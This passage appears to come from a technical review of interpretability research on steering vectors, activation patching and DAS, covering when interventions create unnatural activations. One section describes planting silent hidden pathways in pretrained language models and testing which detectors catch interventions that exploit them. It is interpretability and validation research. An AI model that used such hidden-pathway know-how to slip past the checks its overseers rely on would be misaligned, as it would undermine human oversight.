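Akar concludes that an input can produce the same behavior as a steering vector. This seems to contradict Mishra and colleagues because the two papers use different standards: Akar accepts an approximate match that produces the same behavior, while Mishra and colleagues' theorems require an exact one. Neither the theorems nor successful steering with access to a model's activations shows whether users who can only send text could do the same.

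In another of Akar's experiments, the search could use any input vectors, as in Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem, rather than only text. It came closer to the steered activations than it did with text. At half the earlier steering strength, this raised Gemma's share of German replies from 53.3% to 96.7%. When Akar replaced each input vector with the one for the nearest real token, Gemma no longer answered any of the prompts in German.

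## How far common interventions depart from natural activations

The theorems about steering show that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation, but they don't quantify the difference. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined how far common interventions move activations from natural ones, and when this makes a researcher's conclusion false. They found that such divergence is common and that some of it is harmless.

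### Swapping one coordinate on a disk

Patching can produce an unnatural activation even when each coordinate stays within its natural range. Suppose that activations have two coordinates and the natural ones fill a disk of radius r centered at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate from (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), whose distance from the center is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% farther than the edge of the disk. A researcher who checked one coordinate at a time would find nothing unusual.

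Such swaps are common. If the source and base are random points on the edge, at angles a and b, the patched point is (r cos a, r sin b), which lies outside the disk whenever cos²a is greater than cos²b. By symmetry, this happens for half of all pairs, and the other half land inside. The average squared distance from the center is still r², so measuring it would not reveal the problem either.

Rotating the axes, as DAS does, makes no difference here, because a disk is unchanged by rotation. Swaps are guaranteed to produce natural activations only if every natural value of one coordinate can occur with every natural value of the other, as in a square.

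### Departures in common methods

Mean-difference patching, like steering with a difference of averages, moves a whole group of activations without changing its shape. If one group's values range from 0 to 4 with an average of 2, and another's range from 9 to 11 with an average of 10, adding 8 moves the first group to between 8 and 12. Its average now matches the second group's, but any values below 9 or above 11 are outside the second group's range.

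A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers often replace the original activation with this reconstruction, which removes whatever the dictionary fails to capture from the run. Boundless DAS learns both the rotation and how many rotated coordinates to swap, and it has the same difficulty as the swap on the disk. According to Liu and Chen, the results of Grant and colleagues show that divergence is common across patching, DAS and sparse-autoencoder reconstructions.

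One way to measure the departure is to take the distance from the patched activation to the nearest natural one. Another, which Grant and colleagues used, is to fit a flat surface to the nearest natural activations and measure how far the patched activation lies from it. Either distance should be compared with the same measurement for natural activations, since they also differ from one another. A distance of 5 is large if natural activations usually have a neighbor within 1, but unremarkable if their nearest neighbors are usually 10 away.

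### Harmless departures

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it lies in the "behavioral null-space" of the layer, meaning that it doesn't change the result of the rest of the computation. For a single matrix, this is the ordinary null space. Their example is the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2), which sends the vector (1, 1) to zero. An activation of (3, 1) gives the output (2, 4). Adding five times (1, 1) changes the activation to (8, 6), but the output is still (2, 4).

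In a network with nonlinear units, whether a change is harmless can depend on where it starts. Suppose that the radius of the disk is 1 and that a later unit computes

u = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1.5)

Adding (0.5, 0.5) to the activation (0, 0) leaves u at zero, but adding it to (0.7, 0.7) gives (1.2, 1.2) and raises u to 0.9. So in a real network, a change that has no effect on one prompt may affect another.

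### Pernicious departures

The same unit can mislead a researcher. On the disk, h₁ + h₂ is at most √2 (about 1.41), so u is zero on every natural input. But a swap that produces (1, 1) raises u to 0.5.

Suppose the network has a third number, z, which is 1 on some inputs and −1 on others, and outputs "yes" when z + 4u is positive. Natural inputs always have u = 0, so z alone decides the answer. Take a source with h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and z = 1, and a base with h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1 and z = −1. If we patch only h₁, the base becomes (1, 1), z stays at −1, and the score is −1 + 4 × 0.5 = 1. The answer changes from "no" to "yes", as we would expect if h₁ stored the fact that decides it. The network never uses h₁ that way, so the patch has confirmed a false hypothesis through a hidden pathway. Holding u at zero would turn the answer back to "no".

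Grant and colleagues also warn of dormant behavioral changes, which don't appear in the tested setting. Suppose the network subtracts 4u from z instead of adding it, and only for questions in French. A researcher who patches both h₁ and z from the same source into the same base gets a score of 1 in English, the expected "yes". In French the score is 1 − 2 = −1, and the answer is "no", although natural inputs with z = 1 give "yes" in both languages. The researcher has found the right variable, but the patch has a side effect that doesn't show up in English tests.

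One way to look for such effects is to isolate the part of a patched activation that natural variation does not account for, add it to the activations of ordinary prompts, and see whether the output changes. Grant and colleagues proposed such a procedure, and Liu and Chen's version uses 32 prompts and records the largest change. If the output doesn't change for any prompt, the departure is probably harmless for similar prompts. In the French example, the procedure would detect the effect only if at least one prompt were in French.

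### The same departure can be harmless for one claim and not another

Grant and colleagues distinguish the claim that a researcher has found *a* computational pathway that does some task from the stronger claim that the researcher has found *the* pathway that does it. In the network with z and u, patching h₁ supports only the weaker claim. That may be enough for someone who only wants to change the answer, but explaining how the network works usually requires the stronger claim.

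In their smaller matrix example, moving the activation from (3, 1) to (8, 6) leaves the output unchanged, so the move is harmless to any claim about the output. But the first coordinate's contribution to the first output rises from 3 to 8, and the second coordinate's falls from −1 to −6. A researcher who measured these contributions would get numbers that the network never produces on its own.

This makes it impossible to label an intervention permanently harmless. Its distance from natural activations is also a poor guide to whether it is harmless, since the hidden unit above begins to respond only 0.06 outside the disk. Liu and Chen reached the same conclusion about distance by testing distance measures on interventions whose mechanism they already knew.

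### Training patches to resemble natural activations

DAS normally trains on the patched network's answer. Grant and colleagues adapted a different training objective, the Counterfactual Latent (CL) loss, from earlier work by Grant. The CL loss's target is the activation we would expect to occur naturally if the algorithm's variables had the values that the patch is meant to give them.

They tested the loss in a synthetic setting and on a price-tagging task, in which a language model judges whether a price falls within a given range. An algorithm might use one variable for whether the price is above the lower limit and another for whether it is below the upper limit. If a patch is meant to change the first from false to true and leave the second true, the loss takes its target from ordinary prompts on which both are true.

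The network with z and u shows why this can help. On natural inputs that give "yes", z is 1. Patching h₁ gives the right answer but leaves z at −1, so the patched activation is far from the target. DAS can close that gap only by including z in the swap. The answer alone doesn't reveal the gap, because both routes lead to "yes".

In both settings, adding the CL loss to Boundless DAS kept patched activations closer to natural ones. In some cases, interventions also worked better on inputs unlike those used for training. But Liu and Chen object that the loss reduces divergence in general, not pernicious divergence specifically. Patches could be much closer to natural activations on average and still activate a hidden unit, especially one that responds just outside the natural range. The loss is also limited to the patches that a method allows. For example, if the natural activations fill a disk,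 every rotation leads to the same departures. The loss's targets also depend on the researcher's hypothesis, because it determines which natural inputs count as having the right variable values.

### Straight paths through curved sets

On the disk, swapping can push an activation outward. Steering between two activations can instead move it inward, through a middle region where no natural activations lie. For example, language models arrange their activations for the days of the week in a loop. If the loop were a circle of radius 1, steering in a straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the center. The midpoint of that line would be between 0.8 and 1.2 from each of the seven days, while neighboring days would be only 0.87 apart.

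In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) measured what happens along such paths. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four months after January?" and gave it similar tasks for weekdays, letters and people's ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the layer 28 activations across all questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's output probabilities.

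Distances along the two curves matched closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

The researchers then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points between one answer and another, along either a straight line or the fitted curve. Along the curve, the probability moved in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbors, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. The summed distance of the outputs from the curve of natural outputs was on average about 2.8 times larger for straight paths.

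*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure with numbers. It starts from activations for which a language model predicts values centered on 300, and steers them in a straight line toward activations for values centered on 700. When the center reaches 500, the predictions are much more spread out than the model's natural predictions.

The pattern also appears outside text. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next video frame in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must build momentum to leave a valley. When they steered the activations in a straight line from one position to another, the predicted frames showed a blurred car that then jumped to the end point. When they steered along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. The curve folds back on itself, so positions far apart in the valley have nearby activations, and straight-line distance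 had almost no correlation (0.06) with distance along the output curve.

### Optimizing for natural outputs

The most relevant experiment for optimized interventions worked in the opposite direction, from outputs to activations. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the curve of natural outputs and used optimization to find activations that would produce it. The optimization used no information about where the natural activations were. They then measured how closely the path of optimized activations followed the curve fitted to the natural ones, on a scale where 1 means the path lies exactly on the curve.

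| Task | Output departure, straight path | Output departure, fitted curve | Match to curve, straight path | Match to curve, optimized path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The optimized paths bent back toward the natural activations in every task, though only about halfway for ages. The opposite happened with the layer-8 MLP in GPT-2 small, where training a direction to change a name produced one that the model does not use. Many activations can produce the same single answer, but there are fewer ways to reproduce a whole set of probabilities at every point of a path, including the small probabilities that natural outputs give to neighboring days.

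The experiment also constrained the search to 32 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, the ones along which natural activations for the task vary most. The optimizer therefore couldn't search most of the directions that could contain a dormant pathway. And the score doesn't measure movement in directions that the reference path doesn't use. So the experiment doesn't show that an unrestricted search for natural outputs would find natural activations.

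The three-unit network that copies its input is a counterexample to any such general rule, because patching its mixture of units 1 and 2 creates a state that no input produces but still gives exactly the natural output. Optimizing for that output would therefore not favor the natural state. Whether optimization leaves the natural activations or returns to them depends on how much its objective requires and which directions it may use.

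Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that positions along fitted curves could serve as the variables in causal abstraction, which would rule out the arbitrary maps that matched algorithms to random networks. This restriction is sensible where it applies, but they relied on knowing the order of days, letters and ages in advance to fit the curves. Nobody has a comparable ordering for refusal or sycophancy, and the researchers leave such concepts to future work, along with intermediate steps of a computation that never appear in the output.

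They did find similar results for patterns the model could not have learned in training. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model long sequences of these words, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet that matched the grid, and moving along the sheet could change the predicted row and column independently.

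### What stronger steering costs

Models often tolerate small departures from natural activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations lie in separate basins and that successive layers pull a disturbed activation back toward the natural ones. On this hypothesis, steering changes behavior when it moves an activation from one basin into another. That would fit the earlier finding that steered activations moved closer to prompted ones in later layers.

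A large enough push should then damage the model's abilities. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its mathematical account that these abilities decline steadily as steering moves activations farther from the region where training concentrated them. Measurements of the actual decline therefore have to come from other work.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using vectors computed from differences between average activations. Raj steered each of seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, both up and down, which gives 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction. After choosing a layer for each behavior, Raj looked for the steering strength that changed the behavior most without losing more than a fixed number of percentage points on any of three benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science and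 common sense. The limit applied to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Raj then tested the chosen settings on new questions to see whether the behavior still changed and the losses stayed within the limit.

| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Of these, passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

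Under the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behavior, so nearly all the failures were on the benchmarks. Some of these failures may be statistical noise because, as Raj notes, the confidence intervals are wide compared with a limit of one point.

Abilities that weren't used to choose the strength declined more. With the settings chosen under the three-point limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, so the models gave the actual next token about 6% less probability. The increase was greater when the added vector was larger relative to the activation (a rank correlation of 0.82). Accuracy on grade-school math problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. This estimate is rough because each test had only 64 problems and the decline was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

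These results agree with *Why Steering Works* but don't test its central assumption, because Raj measured the strength of the intervention rather than how far the resulting activations were from natural ones. The weekday loop shows that the two can differ. A long move along the curve may end at another natural activation, while a shorter move into the middle of the loop does not.

Damage alone does not explain the changes in behavior. Raj compared the steering vectors with random directions, some of the same size and some scaled to disturb predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended choice by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while the random directions had almost no effect.

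That comparison used questions with two possible answers. Steering had less consistent effects on free-form replies, which another language model scored from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behavior. Sycophancy scored 1.35 with downward steering, 2.29 without steering, and 2.77 with upward steering. Hallucination scored 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in *either* direction. A vector that controlled hallucination should have lowered the score in one direction and raised it in the other, so the simplest explanation here is that steering in either direction made the models less reliable.

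## Hidden pathways planted in language models on purpose

In the small network with the disk, we knew that patching h₁ worked through a hidden unit because we had designed the unit. We don't have that knowledge of a pretrained language model, so we can't check which successful interventions are misleading or whether a test for misleading ones works. Liu and Chen addressed this by adding hidden pathways of their own to pretrained models. They could then measure how often interventions relied on those pathways and which tests detected this reliance.

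The experiments used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and included 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. In the pronoun task described earlier, the model chooses between "he" and "she". In the agreement task, it continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". The benchmark includes only prompts for which the model's logit for the correct answer is more than 1 higher than its logit for the wrong answer.

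### Building a pathway that stays silent

Each planted unit reads the input to an MLP layer at the last token, two or four layers after the intervention. If x is this input and d is a direction of length 1, the unit computes

a = max(0, d·x − b)

Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value that d·x reaches on any benchmark prompt, by 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations of d·x across prompts.

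Suppose d·x ranges from −2 to 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the gap is 0.5, so b is 3.5. The largest natural value gives 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the unit outputs 0 on every prompt. If an intervention raises d·x to 4.5, the unit outputs 1. In most configurations, an overshoot of one standard deviation shifts the logit difference by about 3, which multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 20.

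The units are inactive on the benchmark prompts, but other text could activate them, just as a dormant direction may vary on untested inputs.

Each altered model has 24 planted units. Half of them read directions along which x varies a lot, so an intervention can trigger them by pushing an ordinary change too far. The other half read directions along which x hardly varies, like Makelov and colleagues' dormant directions. Liu and Chen made some units push toward the answer that normally goes with a high value of d·x. These units are the most likely to make a false hypothesis look right.

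The pathways come in four kinds, which differ in where the units send their output:

- *Silent* pathways consist of new units that write directly in favor of particular answers.
- *Hijack* pathways send extra input to one existing MLP neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- *Distributed* pathways spread the extra input over 64 such neurons.
- *In-range* pathways spread it over 128 neurons and clip each one so that it stays within its natural range.

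Silent, hijack and distributed pathways are visible in individual units, because at least one unit can take a value that it never takes on the benchmark prompts. With an in-range pathway, each unit stays within its usual range and only the combination of values is unnatural, as with the earlier example of the point (1, 1) outside the disk.

### Switching the pathways off

Liu and Chen label an intervention by comparing its result with the pathways on and off. Suppose an intervention is meant to change "he" to "she", and "she" wins by 2 logits with the pathways on. If "he" wins with them off, they count the intervention as a wrong-mechanism success.

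If "she" still leads by 0.8 logits with the pathways off, the pathways supplied 1.2 logits of the 2-logit margin. Liu and Chen call such a decision pathway-dominated because the pathways supplied more than half of its margin, even though the model's own mechanism would have given the same answer. Pathway-dominated successes include all wrong-mechanism successes, plus cases like this one.

### Which route DAS takes

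Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models to see whether it would use the planted pathways or the model's own mechanism. They also trained a restricted version that could not use the 32 directions along which activations at the site vary most (the top 32 principal components) or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. If the excluded directions contain all of the model's own signal, any success of restricted DAS must come from something other than that signal.

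The table gives the range across the three visible kinds of pathway.

| Model and task | Pathway-dominated share of DAS successes | Success rate of restricted DAS | Pathway-dominated share of restricted successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, pronouns | 90–95% | 12–26% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 81–91% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 86–97% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 95–100% | 8–10% | about 100% |
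| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.2–7% | 2–3% | 45–80% |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 17–26% | 16–24% | 20–25% |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 46–47% | 22–24% | 50–51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 47–76% | 8–10% | about 100% |

In GPT-2, the planted pathways dominated only 0.2% to 7% of DAS's successes on agreement, where the natural signal is strong, compared with 81% to 100% on the pronoun task across the four models. An optimizer is unlikely to use a shortcut when the model's own mechanism is just as easy to control. But the share on agreement was much higher in the larger models, so a task with a strong natural signal in one model may offer less protection against shortcuts in another.

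DAS used in-range pathways less. They dominated 6% to 25% of its successes on pronouns and 7% to 38% on agreement.

Directions learned without optimizing on the altered model can also trigger a pathway. Liu and Chen took directions that DAS had learned in the unmodified models and scaled the patch by factors of 0.2 to 4. Visible pathways dominated 31% to 77% of the resulting successes on the pronoun task. A direction that is harmless at its usual strength can therefore mislead researchers when they enlarge the patch.

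The restricted version reproduces the problem that Makelov and colleagues found in the layer-8 MLP. In GPT-2, every success of restricted DAS on the pronoun task with visible pathways depended mainly on those pathways. But in the two Pythia models, many of its successes on agreement did not. Liu and Chen suggest that the natural signal for singular and plural extends beyond the 32 excluded components. Success outside a model's main directions therefore does not prove that a hidden pathway exists.

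### Why distance is a poor warning sign

A useful test should give wrong-mechanism successes higher scores than genuine ones. Liu and Chen measure this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. If wrong-mechanism successes score 3 and 5, and genuine ones score 2 and 4, the wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that genuine successes tend to score higher.

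On the pronoun task, both the distance to the nearest natural activation and local-PCA distance (the flat-surface measure that Grant and colleagues used) had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 across all models and pathways. By either measure, wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

As a simplified example, suppose we steer a model along one direction. The model's own mechanism changes the answer after a shift of 3 units, and a planted pathway changes it after a shift of 1. With shifts between 1 and 3, every success depends on the pathway. Shifts beyond 3 would succeed even with the pathway off, so they count as genuine. The smaller shifts are therefore the misleading ones, even though the larger shifts look more suspicious. Liu and Chen suggest a similar explanation for their results.

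Across all interventions, including failed ones, distance to the nearest natural activation identified pathway-dominated decisions with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 for visible pathways. Small changes often do nothing, while larger ones are more likely to set off a pathway. Among successful interventions, which are the ones researchers draw conclusions from, this relationship disappeared or reversed.

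Reversing the rule to distrust the closest successes wouldn't work reliably either. On agreement in the Pythia models, the two distances had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.62, so the reversed rule would perform at about chance or worse.

A DAS patch can also activate a hidden pathway without being large. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the vector it adds is never longer than the difference between the two natural activations it starts from.

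*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (models that score replies, often to train other models), uses this kind of check. It flags patched activations whose Mahalanobis distance from natural ones exceeds 2. This distance gives more weight to shifts in directions where natural activations vary little. The library labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference's effect, and harmless otherwise.

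But a genuine success can also be far from natural activations, and it has a large effect by definition. The default threshold of 2 also looks too low. With the library's formula, the average *squared* distance of natural activations is about equal to their number of dimensions. Activations with 768 dimensions would typically have a distance of about 28, so the threshold would flag nearly all of them unless the library rescales the distance somewhere.

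### Testing what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at the layers after the intervention. It first uses natural prompts to record the range of each MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer. (The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end.) After an intervention, it reruns the model and holds every later neuron within its range for the answer that the intervention produced. It does this layer by layer, so later layers receive the corrected values. Then

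HPC = (margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical natural margin

HPC is zero if the margin grows. In the network with the disk, patching h₁ raises the score from −1 to 1, and holding the hidden unit at its natural value of 0 returns the score to −1. This drop is twice the typical margin of 1 on natural inputs, so HPC is (1 − (−1))/1 = 2.

A change that later layers ignore does not alter their neurons, so its HPC is zero. Liu and Chen tested this in a small synthetic network, using thresholds that caught 90% of the pernicious cases. At those thresholds, distance measures at the intervention site also flagged 93% to 100% of harmless changes, while HPC flagged none.

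In the language models, they also tested Grant and colleagues' procedure, which adds the unnatural part of an activation to ordinary prompts. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among successful interventions. Each range covers all four models and, for visible pathways, all three kinds of pathway.

| Test | Visible, pronouns | Visible, agreement | In-range, pronouns | In-range, agreement |
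|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.44 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.32–0.73 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Unnatural part added to ordinary prompts | 0.57–0.86 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.46–0.59 |
| HPC | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.63–0.94 |
| HPC with projection | 0.82–0.93 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.75–0.90 |

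HPC did well on visible pathways, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00, partly because of how the test was designed. For silent pathways, holding the new units at their natural value of 0 is almost the same as switching the pathways off, which is how Liu and Chen determined the right label. They treat the visible pathways as a sanity check and the in-range ones as the informative test.

Clamping mostly failed that test, except on agreement in GPT-2, where it had an AUROC of 0.94. Clamping changes little if every neuron is already within its natural range. For example, the point (1, 1) is outside the disk, but limiting each coordinate to its natural range of −1 to 1 leaves it unchanged.

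A second version of HPC is meant to detect unnatural combinations. Before clamping, it moves each later layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations that go with the same answer. In the Pythia models, this raised AUROC on in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85. But on pronouns, AUROC was only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B. No test that Liu and Chen tried on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B was reliably better than chance.

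Small differences between these scores mean little. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The scores in the table are also averages over configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions instead, HPC's AUROC for visible pathways on the pronoun task in GPT-2 was only 0.68 to 0.77. HPC's advantage over local-PCA distance is much larger than this uncertainty. In the three larger models, it was at least 0.26 on visible pathways with every random seed.

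### Training DAS to avoid the pathways

If later layers reveal a hidden pathway, DAS could learn to avoid it during training. Liu and Chen added a penalty that grows as MLP activations after the intervention move away from those of natural runs with the intended answer. Unlike the CL loss, which is computed on the patched activation itself, this penalty measures the patch's effect on the rest of the network.

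The penalty was tested in GPT-2 by intervening at layer 2 with pathways planted at layer 4. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, it cut the share of successes dominated by the planted pathways from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%, while DAS's success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. DAS could have used the model's own mechanism without the penalty, but ordinary training didn't favor that mechanism over the planted pathways.

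The penalty did not fix restricted DAS. Its success rate fell from 34.5–66% to 17–41%, and hidden pathways still dominated 92–100% of the successes. With the main natural directions excluded, a solution that incurred the penalty could still score better overall if it produced the correct answer. A penalty can help DAS choose a natural route over a hidden one only if the search includes both.

We also don't know whether the penalty would work against in-range pathways. In the matching runs without the penalty, those pathways didn't dominate any of unrestricted DAS's successes, so the penalty had nothing to correct. Liu and Chen have tested the penalty only in GPT-2.

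### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

The altered models can't show how often ordinary training creates hidden pathways, because Liu and Chen chose how many to add and how strong to make them. To look for natural examples, they ran similar interventions on the unmodified models. They also added the name task from GPT-2 small for all models except Pythia-1.4B.

Where there were no planted pathways to switch off, they used HPC and counted a success as suspect if clamping removed more than one typical natural margin. For whole-activation patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in any model and task, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B. In a small additional test, one of 599 successes was suspect in an instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and none of 591 were in its base version.

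These low numbers are good evidence against frequent reliance on visible pathways. On the altered models, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways. But it caught at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways, so the check would find almost nothing even if natural in-range pathways were common.

The results of restricted DAS varied by model. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, when Liu and Chen excluded only the top component and the direction that ordinary DAS had found. None of these 2,232 successes was suspect. This supports Wu and colleagues' position in the earlier dispute over illusions, because a model's own signal may extend well beyond its most obvious direction.

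In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on agreement were suspect (49 of 154 when the researchers excluded one component and 47 of 155 when they excluded four). On pronouns, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these came from interventions at the last token in layer 20. Whole-activation and mean-difference patches there produced no suspect successes, and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808.

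In the suspect cases, the intervention pushed neurons that are active on ordinary prompts outside their usual range. These cases did not depend on normally inactive neurons. The interventions also had 2.5 to 7 times the local-PCA distance of whole-activation patches at the same place. So a large distance may accompany a problem in a particular case, even though distance is unreliable as a general test.

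Liu and Chen call these successes unconfirmed candidates. Restricted DAS succeeded on only 6% of the agreement examples, and 30% of those successes were suspect, or about 2% of all attempts. Later layers can also react to clamping and make the original decision seem more dependent on the clamped neurons than it was.

The threshold can also flag interventions whose answer doesn't depend on a hidden pathway. In the 1.5-billion-parameter base model with planted hijack pathways, HPC flagged 283 of 447 successes, but turning the pathways off changed the answer in only 116 of the 447. The answer therefore stayed the same in at least 167 of the flagged successes. Some of the candidates in Qwen2.5-7B may be similar, with unusual activity that strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway.

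The natural ranges come from the same simple sentence templates as the interventions. A neuron value that never occurs in sentences about keys and cabinets might be ordinary in a news article. Testing on more varied text could therefore rule out some of the candidates.

HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it doesn't directly test pathways through attention or at other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,300 places where DAS had an effect but whole-activation patching did not. When they held later attention at its unpatched values, 75% of DAS's total effect at those places disappeared, which suggests that this gap in HPC's coverage matters.

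This is consistent with the low counts from HPC. Most of the effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz found were far too small to change an answer, while Liu and Chen examined only interventions that changed one. The two studies also use different standards. An effect that whole-activation patching doesn't produce might come from a hidden pathway, or from a familiar one that the trained direction controls in an unusual way.

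DAS still produced these effects when it was trained toward more natural output targets. Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained it to match the size of the effect of switching the whole input and, separately, to match the source prompt's next-token probabilities. Patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect at 4,630 places. DAS had a significant positive effect, also significantly larger than the patch's, at 4,354 of those places with the first target and 3,720 with the second.

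## Board positions that no legal game contains

Liu and Chen trained DAS to produce a chosen answer, and it often did so by whatever means worked. In an older experiment with the board game Othello, researchers instead changed a model's activations until a separate classifier decoded a different board from them, then looked at which moves the model predicted. Some of the altered boards could not occur in any legal game, but the predicted moves were almost always legal on those boards.

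### A model trained only on moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's color. All the enclosed discs then change color. One move can therefore change squares far from the one played, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

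Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token stands for a square, and the model learned to predict the next token. The researchers gave it no rules and no information about the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When they trained it without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorized games.

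### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small network with one hidden layer, for each of the 64 squares. Each probe classified its square as empty, black or white from the model's activation. In the best layer, the probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained model. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, so the researchers concluded that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way".

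To change one square, they kept the probe fixed and ran gradient descent on the activation x:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α is the step size. Repeating this step moves the activation until the probe outputs the new color.

One edit was not enough, because attention in later layers can bring in information from earlier moves, whose activations the researchers had not changed. In one example, they changed C4 to black at the fifth layer, but the probe's output returned to the original color at the next layer. They repeated the edit at every later layer, and C4 eventually stayed black. Editing five layers, starting with the fourth, gave the best results. Earlier layers did not yet contain a reliable representation of the board, and edits to only the last layers changed the probe's output but left too little computation to change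 the predicted moves.

### One altered board

We can check a small example by hand. Letters stand for rows, from top to bottom, and numbers for columns. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays E3, which encloses the white disc on E4 and turns it black. Now suppose we edit the activation so that it represents E4 as white again.

| Board | Black discs | White discs | White's legal moves |
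|---|---|---|---|
| After black plays E3 | D4, E3, E4, E5 | D5 | D3, F3, F5 |
| With E4 changed to white | D4, E3, E5 | D5, E4 | C4, D3, E2, E6, F5 |

With a white disc on E4, F3 is no longer legal, because it depended on enclosing a black disc there. Three new moves become legal: C4 encloses D4, E2 encloses E3, and E6 encloses E5. No legal game contains this board, because Black's first move always turns exactly one disc, leaving four black discs and one white.

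The model's only input is still the move E3. If the edit works, the five squares with the highest probabilities should be the five legal moves on the altered board. Li and colleagues counted one error for each illegal square in the top five and one for each legal square left out. If the edit did nothing, the top five might be D3, F3, F5 and two squares that are illegal on both boards, which would give six errors.

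They tested 1,000 altered boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot:

| Altered boards | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Not reachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Every square wrongly included replaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.06 errors is about 30 pairs in 1,000 cases, so the predicted moves were exactly right for roughly 97% or more of the impossible boards. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* gives another example of an impossible board, with two separate blocks of discs. A real game cannot produce this board because every new disc has to touch an existing one.

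### Why this suggests a general mechanism

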